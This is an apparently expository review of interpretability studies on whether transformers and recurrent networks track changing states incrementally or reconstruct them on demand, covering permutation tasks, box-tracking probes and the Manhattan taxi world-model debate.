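A model that reads a list of 1,000 swaps could compute each new arrangement from the previous one as it reads, which is called incremental updating. Or it could work out the answer from the whole list only when a question arrives, which is called reconstruction. Both methods give the same answers when they work, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

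The evidence so far doesn't settle whether models update a state at each step or reconstruct it when asked. Othello-GPT may compute each board afresh from the list of moves. The fixed-depth argument rules out a long chain of updates inside the network, but it doesn't rule out reconstruction.

### Combining neighboring events

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues trained networks on a million sequences of 100 random rearrangements of three or five items. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and others used larger Pythia models, GPT-2 models or untrained networks. The network had to output the resulting order after each rearrangement. The researchers worked out what internal signs each of four possible algorithms would leave. They found no sign that any network applied the rearrangements one at a time or found the whole answer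 in a fixed number of layers. The networks consistently learned one of the other two algorithms.

One of these combines neighboring events in pairs, much like the construction in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. The table shows it on eight swaps among the five people.

| | Swaps 1–2 | Swaps 3–4 | Swaps 5–6 | Swaps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | A–B, B–C | A–D, C–E | B–D, A–C | D–E, A–B |
| Layer 1 | B C A D E | D B E A C | C D A B E | B A C E D |
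| Layer 2 | | D C E B A (swaps 1–4) | | D C A E B (swaps 5–8) |
| Layer 3 | | | | B E D A C (swaps 1–8) |

Each string lists whose room A, B, C, D and E end up in, relative to the start of that stretch of swaps. "B C A D E" means A ends up in B's old room, B in C's and C in A's, while D and E stay put. To combine the first two strings, the network looks up each letter of the second string in the first. A ends swaps 3–4 in the room D had before them, and D had not moved in swaps 1–2, so the combined string starts with D. B stays put in swaps 3–4 but had already taken C's room, so the next letter is C. If A to E start in rooms 1 to 5 in order, the last string gives A2 B5 C4 D1 E3, the same result as applying the eight swaps one by one.

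In general, let $h_{t,\ell}$ be the combined rearrangement that the network holds at event $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}$$

with the earlier stretch written first. Each layer doubles the number of events that a position covers.

The network outputs a state after every event, but it doesn't update that state incrementally. It computes the arrangement after swap 7, for example, but doesn't use it to compute the arrangement after swap 8. The string for swaps 5–8 describes what those swaps would do to any arrangement, not where anybody is.

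To identify the algorithm, Li and colleagues changed the first event of a sequence, which changed the answer, then copied activations from the original run back into the first few positions at one layer. If the original answer returned, those positions still carried information the network needed. In the table, the effect of swap 1 has reached position 4 by layer 2, so restoring positions 1 to 3 at that layer should do nothing, while restoring positions 1 to 4 should bring the original answer back. The number of early positions that no longer matter should double with each layer, whereas it would grow by only one per layer in a network that applied events one at a time. The results matched the doubling pattern, and probes could read states from exponentially longer sequences at deeper layers. The researchers caution that the algorithm would have to produce these patterns, but they don't prove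 that the networks use it, so the networks may do something more complicated.

### Odd or even first

The second algorithm starts with parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Parity is the same whichever swaps are used to produce the rearrangement. A network can find the parity of the final arrangement by counting the odd events, and this cuts the 120 possibilities to 60. The example above has eight swaps, so its result is even. Parity was harder to find in the training sequences, because each event could rearrange all the items at once and the network had to recognize which events were odd.

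Some attention heads in the early layers did this by attending mostly to odd events. In the five-item networks of this type, the clearest such head favored odd events at 84 percent of the sequence lengths tested, versus 6 percent for the closest candidate in networks that only combined pairs. The network then worked out the rest of the arrangement by combining pairs as before. With three items, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three, and a probe at around the second layer gave the correct one a probability of about a third.

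Parity networks first learn whether the arrangement is odd or even across all 100 events, then learn the arrangement itself, while the other type learns both together. Which algorithm a network learns depends more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. Pretrained Pythia models tended to combine pairs from the start, those without pretraining tended to use parity, and GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity algorithm when they were first trained on parity alone.

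Both types of network were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, after which accuracy fell steeply. In parity networks, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the arrangement did. Networks that only combined pairs were generally more accurate on longer inputs. In a small experiment that lengthened the training sequences in stages, they could handle 50 events after training on 25, while the parity networks could not. The pairwise algorithm needs just one more layer to handle twice as many events, so the cutoff near the training length probably reflects what the networks learned more than a shortage of layers.

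Running more layers for longer inputs helps, but the benefit is limited. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 2 to 10 swaps of five items. One was an ordinary seven-layer transformer, and another ran a single layer once for each swap.

| Swaps | Seven layers | One layer per swap, reused |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 100% | 100% |
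| 11–19 | 28.1% | 90.6% |
| 20–40 | 0% | 4.6% |

A larger looped network reached 35.1 percent on 20 to 40 swaps, but no network did much better than chance beyond 40. A moderate number of extra passes improved accuracy, which suggests that the looped network doesn't process exactly one swap per pass. Its success depended on each swap being a single token. When several tokens described each swap, the looped network could still learn the training range, but it got only 0.3 percent of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps right.

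### Knowing part of the state

A network that tracks only the parity has a correct but incomplete description of the state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied such partial descriptions in general and found that networks can keep tracking them long after losing the exact state.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, are in three separate rooms, and each line of a document names two rooms whose occupants swap. There are six possible arrangements. Someone who follows only C can sort these arrangements into three groups, one for each room C could be in.

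| C's room | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | A2 B3 C1 or A3 B2 C1 |
| 2 | A1 B3 C2 or A3 B1 C2 |
| 3 | A1 B2 C3 or A2 B1 C3 |

If C is in room 3 and the occupants of rooms 2 and 3 swap, C moves to room 2, wherever A and B are. The reader can therefore track the right group through any number of events without knowing the full arrangement.

Mathematicians call these groups cosets. Forming them starts with a set of rearrangements that includes "no change" and in which combining or undoing members always gives another member. Here the set is "no change" and "A and B trade places". An arrangement's coset contains every arrangement that the same events would have produced if a member of this set had come first. The unknown is whether A and B traded places before the first line. Parity also gives cosets, which are two groups of three arrangements.

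Parity has an advantage for a network that combines events in pairs, because the parities of two stretches of a document are enough to give their combined parity. Two odd stretches, for example, are even together. Summaries of C's room can't be combined this way. Suppose the first stretch moves C from room 3 to room 2, and a summary of the second stretch records only that whoever starts in room 3 stays there. C starts the second stretch in room 2, and the summary doesn't record where someone starting there ends up. Cosets whose summaries can be combined come from normal subgroups.

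Zhang and Li trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on sequences of 100 events. One task used the 12 arrangements of four items that an even number of swaps can produce. These fall into three sets of four, called cosets. From event 17 onward, the network chose the right coset 99.96 percent of the time but the right arrangement only 24.98 percent of the time, as expected if it was guessing among the four arrangements in the coset. In a task with all 24 arrangements of four items, networks usually got the parity right (whether the number of swaps was even or odd) and then chose the right arrangement about once in 12. Even after five million training steps, one network on this task could track the exact arrangement for only the first nine events.

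Shuffling the earlier events made little difference to the later predictions in these baseline networks, so they seem to have been counting events without regard to order. The best possible accuracy of such a method after $t$ random events, $C_t$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{f} \le C_t \le \frac{1}{f} + \left(1-\frac{1}{f}\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}}$$

where $f$ is the number of arrangements in each of the smallest cosets that can be identified without knowing the order of events. With four arrangements per coset and 17 events, the upper limit is about 25.7 percent. Five of 21 networks trained with other settings went further, and one distinguished six cosets of four arrangements in a way that did depend on order.

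These results look much worse than those of Li and colleagues, whose networks could track five items for about 100 events. But many of those networks were larger and pretrained, and Zhang and Li accept that the training recipe can determine whether a network learns to track more than cosets.

Recurrent networks gave the clearest example of incremental updating. On the A5 task, all six networks (three LSTMs and three GRUs, a similar type) went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two of the five items. This left three possible arrangements, and accuracy stayed near one third until the networks learned to track the state almost exactly. In four of the networks, three directions in memory were enough to encode the 20 possible placements of the two items, called cosets. The average activations for the cosets lay almost exactly at the corners of a dodecahedron, and each event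 rotated the dodecahedron so that the corner for the current coset moved to the corner for the coset that followed.

To test whether the networks used this code, the researchers copied only these few directions (seven in the other two networks) from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 events, 90.0 to 99.9 percent of predictions matched the first sequence's coset, updated by the second sequence's events. The networks carried a partial state forward and applied each new event to it.

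The cosets in this stage can't be combined across stretches of events. Zhang and Li found no such cosets in standard transformers, which fits the idea that transformers combine stretches of events while recurrent networks apply events one at a time. They don't claim that the architecture makes such cosets impossible, and they did find one in a modified transformer that feeds information from earlier positions back into the network.

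### Boxes whose contents change

Tang and colleagues studied pretrained models reading ordinary English, whereas the networks above were trained on artificial sequences of events. Each text places objects in seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model must complete the sentence with the box's contents. The main experiments used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

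The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at the final "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box, if any, held the object, while a local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. If the model had updated the whole state while reading, both kinds should have been accurate. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30 percent accuracy at every layer, while the local probes came close to 90 percent. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

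The comparison is somewhat uneven, because guessing gives about 12 percent on the global task and 50 percent on the local one. Accuracy also overstates the local result, because most objects aren't in the queried box. At 89 percent accuracy, the local probes identified 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 57 percent of the objects they predicted to be there were. Still, they did far better than the global probes did on the other boxes.

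The researchers also checked whether the model stored each box's contents at the line that last changed them. Probes at the box number in each operation found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box at that point, and 13 percent of the objects they reported were correct. The model also didn't seem to work through the operations one layer at a time after reading the question. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't, even in examples the model answered correctly.

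This kind of evidence is much weaker when the probe is complex. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to read the locations of people and objects from Qwen2.5-7B as it processed short stories. A probe applied to the end of one sentence at a time located people correctly only 50.9 percent of the time. A second decoder, which could carry information from sentence to sentence and had a built-in rule that objects move with whoever holds them, located objects correctly 98.1 percent of the time. But it scored 98.5 percent when given only the raw word vectors of each sentence, before the language model had processed them. Since the decoder could do the tracking itself, its high score isn't evidence that the model had done it.

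Evidence from a single swap also points to reconstruction. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave two Gemma and two Llama models texts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. The models seem to leave the original pairs unchanged and note the swap, rather than record at once that R now holds the sock. When the question mentions R, they look up S instead and retrieve "sock" from the sentence where it first appeared.

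The researchers replaced the activations at the end of the swap sentence with those from a text in which the boxes had different contents. This mainly changed the answer for the box in question, whereas it should have changed the answers for all the boxes if the model had stored the full new state there. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 percent of questions correctly, compared with 34 percent for randomly chosen sets of the same size.

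A single swap requires only one redirection, but after a long series the model would have to follow many in the right order, which is as hard as the room task. Reconstruction avoids updating the state while reading, but it leaves more work for the layers available once the question is known.

### Removed from every box

The model also has to leave out objects that the text says were removed. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks a removed object with a signal in the activations at the object's name, which they call a remove tag. The tag makes the model less likely to give that object as an answer. Its effect is global, so when the text said an object was removed from one box, the model became less likely to name that object for any box.

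Probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the signal at the object's name brought the object back into the model's answers, while erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object. For "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model therefore seems to use the fact that the jar is gone but not which box it left. This is enough for the original texts, since each object appears in only one box.

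The researchers then wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a global tag should cause mistakes. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer fixed those mistakes.

| Situation | Wrongly left out, 13B | Wrongly left out, 70B | Fixed, 13B | Fixed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
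| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first situation is odd because the text gives an impossible instruction, and a reader might suspect that the box number is wrong. The second is a clearer test because the instruction makes sense and has nothing to do with the pill in box 3. The third depends on order, and erasing the tag helped the smaller model much less there. The larger model made so few mistakes in the third situation that its 50 percent repair rate means little.

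### Why the studies disagree

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from those of Li and colleagues because the answers in their own task appear in the text. A model can find "watch" in the line that puts the watch in box 1, but a list of rearrangements doesn't contain the final order of the five items.

The operations on boxes are also easier to combine than swaps, because they only overwrite an object's location. The model gains little from keeping all seven boxes up to date when it can look up the latest line about each object later.

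The training task probably matters too. Li and colleagues scored their networks on the complete arrangement after every event, so the networks had to compute it at every position. Othello-GPT's task is similar because it has to predict legal moves anywhere on the board. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires a model to compute the complete state at every position.

A test in which the text doesn't state the current state supports the first explanation. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had models manage files that could be locked or unlocked. The text gave each file's initial status, and later messages reported that a file's lock had been toggled, but not whether the file was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt. They measured how often the models rated a locked file as more likely to be locked than an unlocked file, where 0.5 is chance.

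| | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, direct | Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toggle since the last written status | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Odd number of toggles since then | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B did worse than chance on files whose status had changed, because it tended to repeat the last status stated in the text. Counting toggles is easy in principle for a transformer, so the failure isn't due to a lack of layers. The model seems to retrieve an answer from the text even when it has to compute one. Qwen3.5-9B did little better than chance on these files, with or without reasoning.

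### What "persistent" should mean

People often describe a model that answers questions about a changing world as having a persistent state, which suggests that the state exists between questions and that new events update it. The recurrent networks of Zhang and Li have such a state, though at first only a partial one. The models that Tang and colleagues studied don't appear to have one, at least not for all the boxes at once. They can still answer correctly because the context contains the record of events, which they can consult again for every question.

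Correct answers after 50 events don't show that a model has stored the state throughout. A better test would be to remove the record after the model has read it. A model with a stored state could continue, while one that reconstructs the state would lack the information it needs. Reconstructed answers may also contradict each other. A model that works out the contents of box R and later those of box S could place the same sock in both.

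Storing a state doesn't always help, however. In some of the file tests by Mouseli and Moayedi, the agent's own earlier notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it and the notes were not updated. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes in its prompt, but in only 10 without them.

The notes helped little when the same model reasoned before every action. In eight-turn episodes, reasoning reduced the share of attempts that broke a lock from 22.8 percent to about 2 percent, and keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt made almost no further difference. In 16-turn episodes, keeping it lowered the share from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. Reconstructing the state at each step worked well when the history was short and complete, but notes became more useful as there was more to reconstruct. This experiment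 always kept the older messages, and notes would presumably matter even more if the software had deleted or summarized them.

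## Whether wrong outputs show a wrong internal map

A model that makes an illegal move may have the wrong map of its world, or it may have the right map but have lost track of its position. These explanations are disputed for transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The team that built the models concluded from their outputs that the models had no coherent street map. Two years later, another team examined one model's internals and found an accurate map, along with a fault in how the model tracks the taxi.

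In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated taxi routes on a graph of 4,580 Manhattan intersections and the 9,846 streets between them. Each route became a line of text with the origin, the destination, a list of turns such as "N NW NE E", and an end marker. The models trained on this text were given no map, and the text didn't identify the intersection the taxi had reached after each turn. In this task, the structure is the street map, and the state is the taxi's current intersection and destination.

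The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time. For new pairs of origins and destinations, the shortest-path model produced the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Legal moves were part of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. But Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect-4 that a model can play legally and know nothing about the game. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. The state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the game and picks each column with probability 1/7. If the board has 1,000 rows and every combination of column heights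 is equally likely, the share of states in which no column is full is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

In all these states, any move the model picks is legal.

Guessing works less often in Manhattan, where there are eight possible directions and an average of about two streets leading out of each intersection, so a random turn is legal only about a quarter of the time. Still, many intersections allow exactly the same turns, so a model can choose a legal turn without tracking its exact location.

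A model that gave the right set of legal moves after every possible sequence would have the rules exactly right. But a model can be nearly right about the next move without being nearly right about the rules. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two states in a finite-state system really differ, some sequence of future moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that looks only one move ahead can miss the difference.

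### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore compared whole continuations. They counted a model as accepting a continuation if it gave every token in it a probability above 1 percent.

The compression test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones after each. The researchers sampled continuations after the first route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second. A pair fails if the model rejects any of them, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

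The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi can go east and then north from the first corner, while from the second it can go east but not then north. The continuation "E N" separates the two corners, and "E" alone does not. The shortest continuations that separate two states form their boundary. Let $B$ be the true boundary and $D$ the set of all continuations that are legal only after the first route. Let $B_m$ and $D_m$ be the same sets according to what the model accepts. Then

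$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model recognizes, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
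| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of them. The other two models did badly on both tests, even though a linear probe could usually read the taxi's position from their activations.

### A map with impossible streets

To see what map the outputs implied, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk model produce routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm then drew the streets those routes would need, using real streets wherever it could and adding a false one only when a route could not be drawn without it. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

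A few random errors could also have distorted the map, so the researchers randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". This control makes independent random errors an unlikely explanation. We can conclude less from it about a model that gets lost, because its mistakes may be systematic and fit together badly on a map.

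Detours also reduced the share of rides the models completed correctly. When random legal turns replaced 10 percent of the shortest-path model's choices, it completed only 8 percent of its rides correctly. The random-walk model still completed all of its rides at that rate, but its success fell to 74 percent when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices, and to 51 percent when each replacement was instead the legal turn the model rated least likely.

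The compression test also exposed problems in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often judged the same new statement differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements.

### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and activation vectors of 1,600 numbers. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average for all intersections. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides.

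They then tested whether the model uses this information. In one test, the taxi is at an intersection X, one move from its goal. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the goal but requires a different turn. The researchers subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's, leaving the text unchanged. In 93 percent of 200 such scenes, the model chose the turn that leads from T to the goal. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8 percent of scenes when the edit used random intersections.

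Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal map includes the streets between intersections. They activated the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and recorded which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct neighbor ranked first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. Linear probes trained to predict where each turn leads were right 89.2 percent of the time on intersections left out of training. The map is very good, though these tests don't recover every street.

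A separate signal gives the direction of the goal. When the researchers set it to a particular direction, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, more than 99 percent of turns were still legal, but success on the longest rides fell from 94 to 23 percent.

### How the model keeps its place

The researchers tested whether the model reconstructs the taxi's position from all the turns or updates a recent position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, they erased the position information stored at earlier turns and left the turns intact. The accuracy with which they could read the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they kept the six latest positions, accuracy was 91.7 percent. When they instead erased the information about past turns, it was 99 percent.

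The model therefore keeps a running estimate of its position, unlike the language models that seem to work out a box's contents only when asked. This is unusually direct evidence that an ordinary transformer trained only to predict the next token can update a state as it goes.

The limit on depth still applies to it. A chain of single-turn updates that ends at layer 18 could reach back only about 18 turns, but rides last up to 99 turns. So the model must also combine several turns at once somewhere, and the erasure experiment doesn't show how.

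### How overlapping directions cause illegal turns

The model has directions for 4,516 intersections but only 1,600 numbers per vector, and most of the variation between these directions fits into 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction makes an angle of about 48 degrees with its nearest neighbor's, so activating one also activates the other at about 67 percent of its strength. If the model writes the true position with strength $w$, and the angle between the two directions is $\theta$, the true intersection leads its neighbor by

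$$w(1-\cos\theta)$$

When the position signal has a healthy strength of about 500, the correct intersection leads by around 165. At a strength of 244, typical of one common type of failure, it leads by only about 80. The model's activations also contain noise, which varies from visit to visit and often contributes 50 to 90 units along an intersection's direction. When the position signal weakens, this noise can make a wrong intersection the most active one, and the model then chooses a turn that is legal at that wrong intersection.

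Most of these slips do no harm. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the real one. The model can use its record of recent positions to correct itself. On difficult rides, it recovered the right intersection within five moves after 68 percent of its slips.

The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map are unusually difficult. The typical distance from origin to goal is 32 moves, compared with nine in training. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent of these rides. The position signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up only 0.1 percent of training-type rides and 5.4 percent of these harder ones, but they account for 57 percent of the illegal turns.

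Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by what was happening inside the model. They then removed the noise from the part of the activations that encodes position, while keeping the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much of the probability on illegal turns disappeared.

| State of the model before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
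| An intersection with a similar direction is most active | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is most active, but others add illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| An intersection with an unrelated direction is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up the ride is active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the model had given illegal turns a total probability below 0.1 percent, and one was drawn by chance. Strengthening the signal for the true position also helped. The researchers could also cause the fault by weakening that signal and adding noise in rides that were going well.

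Forced detours cause the same problem more often. When the least likely legal turn replaced three quarters of the model's choices, 25.6 percent of rides included an illegal turn. A single forced turn did no special damage to the position signal, but many together kept the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on routes unlike any in training.

### Two routes to the same place

The compression test seemed to show that the model doesn't recognize when two routes lead to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues checked the model's activations on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes pointed to the correct intersection.

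The failures came later, because the test scores 30 continuations per pair and every token in all of them must pass. With continuations of 85 tokens, that makes 2,550 predictions per pair. If each prediction had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of falling below the threshold, only 43 percent of pairs would pass, compared with 84 percent for continuations of 17 tokens.

The researchers then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98 percent when the destination was one to four moves away to 17 percent when it was more than 60 moves away. Illegal turns became about 150 times as common per move, although at every distance both routes still led to the correct internal position in nearly every case. A low compression score can therefore mean that the model loses track of its position during the continuation, even if it represented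 it correctly at the start.

A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40, but only 1.8 percent of its rides stayed on real streets. The model treated both routes alike but continued both incorrectly.

### What each side has established

Beckmann and colleagues have shown that a model can have an accurate map and still lose track of its location on it, so wrong outputs don't by themselves show that the map is wrong. The random-walk model's outputs suggested a map full of impossible streets, but its internal map was largely correct, and the model used that map to choose turns.

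Vafa and colleagues were right that a nearly perfect rate of legal turns can hide serious failures. They also defined recovering a world model by behavior, so a model must accept exactly the sequences that the real world allows. The random-walk model still fails by that definition, however good its internal map is. Knowing that the map is correct would not help someone who needs directions across a city full of road closures.

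In the most ambitious repair, the researchers added the correct position to the model's activations after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success with forced detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The map evidently works better when the model is given its correct position. But a program supplied that position by following the turns on the real street map, so the experiment added the kind of separate tracker that the model lacks. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the edit was too weak or something besides location was wrong.

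The reply also doesn't apply to all three models. The averaging method identified only 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy in the shortest-path model, and 17.1 percent in the altered-shortest-path model. Better probes could read the position more often, but editing the model's internal state to put the taxi at another intersection changed the next turn as intended in only about 30 percent of scenes. For these two models, the original conclusion that the internal map is poor looks right.

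Random walks probably teach more about the map because they pass through intersections in many combinations, including inefficient ones. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in small models trained on 4 × 4 grids. Each text gave the squares new names, so the model had to work out the layout from the text. In a model trained on random walks, the researchers could erase the activations for all past directions from layer 8 onward without affecting its ability to complete loops, because by then it had combined the information into a position. Models trained to find shortest paths still depended on the list of directions through all 12 layers.

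### Learning a new task from the same world

A model might use its map for the task it was trained on but not when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the taxi study, developed a test of this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labeled examples, and see which labels it gives to new ones. They repeat this with many sets of labels. The test uses only the model's outputs, whereas an ordinary probe reads its activations.

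If the model generalizes by state, two move lists that lead to the same Othello board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the label the model gives to move list $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the board that results. In their basic form, the two measures are

$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

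$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not made the model more likely to use the board when learning new tasks. In a simpler world, a corridor with five positions, a trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

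The models tended to group states that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to write out the board, a wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This fits what Beckmann and colleagues later found in the taxi model, which represents intersections with the same exits by similar directions. But they also found that this grouping can exist alongside an accurate map and limits the harm from mistakes. If Othello boards are arranged in the same way, a few labels could easily spread from one board to others with the same legal moves, even in a network that represents each board correctly.

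In the best-known result from this test, a transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was cut into 7,000 bins, and the model started with an unrelated vector for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbors. In a simpler setup, the researchers fed in the coordinates as numbers and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well; with two, the reverse was true. Models given more positions made better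 predictions.

So a model without Newton's law may still represent its world coherently, in this case in a way closer to Kepler's geometry. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test of learning new tasks, so they haven't shown that either kind of model would pass it.

### Maps that models encode but do not use

The taxi model learned one city over billions of tokens, but a language model often has to learn the layout of an unfamiliar world from the text it is given. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long random walk on it, written as a list of words. The models' internal vectors for these words generally came to reflect the grid, with the vectors for neighboring squares closer together.

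The researchers then gave examples of a simple rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Four open models reached only about 40 percent accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75 percent. So they could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout they had worked out themselves. The vectors for the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

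Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it is present but does not affect the model's response. Models reliably continued the walk when it was at the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by only a few formatting tokens. Their internal vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two Gemini models were tested further, and they applied the rule almost perfectly when they had the coordinates. These models date from 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones, but it shows that even when a probe finds information in one part of a text, the model may not use it later. In the taxi model, the edits that moved the taxi showed directly that the model used such information.

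### Training a model to predict its next state

Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for the right next turn, however it arrives at that turn. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second goal. A small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer vector $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

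$$\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

This has the same form as the update rule for a state. Training rewards the transformer for producing vectors that make the prediction accurate. If the transformer met both goals perfectly, $h_t$ would contain everything in the history that matters for predicting the future, because one could read off the next token, update the vector, read off the token after that, and so on. The finished model can generate text without the extra network, so an explicit world model exists during training but not necessarily afterward.

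They trained transformers on the taxi random walks for six passes through the data, whereas the original model had one.

| | Ordinary training | Next-latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Success with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% |

A model trained to predict several turns at once also reached 95 percent with detours, but its compression score was only 0.64. The map reconstructed from the next-latent model's routes had only scattered, mostly local errors.

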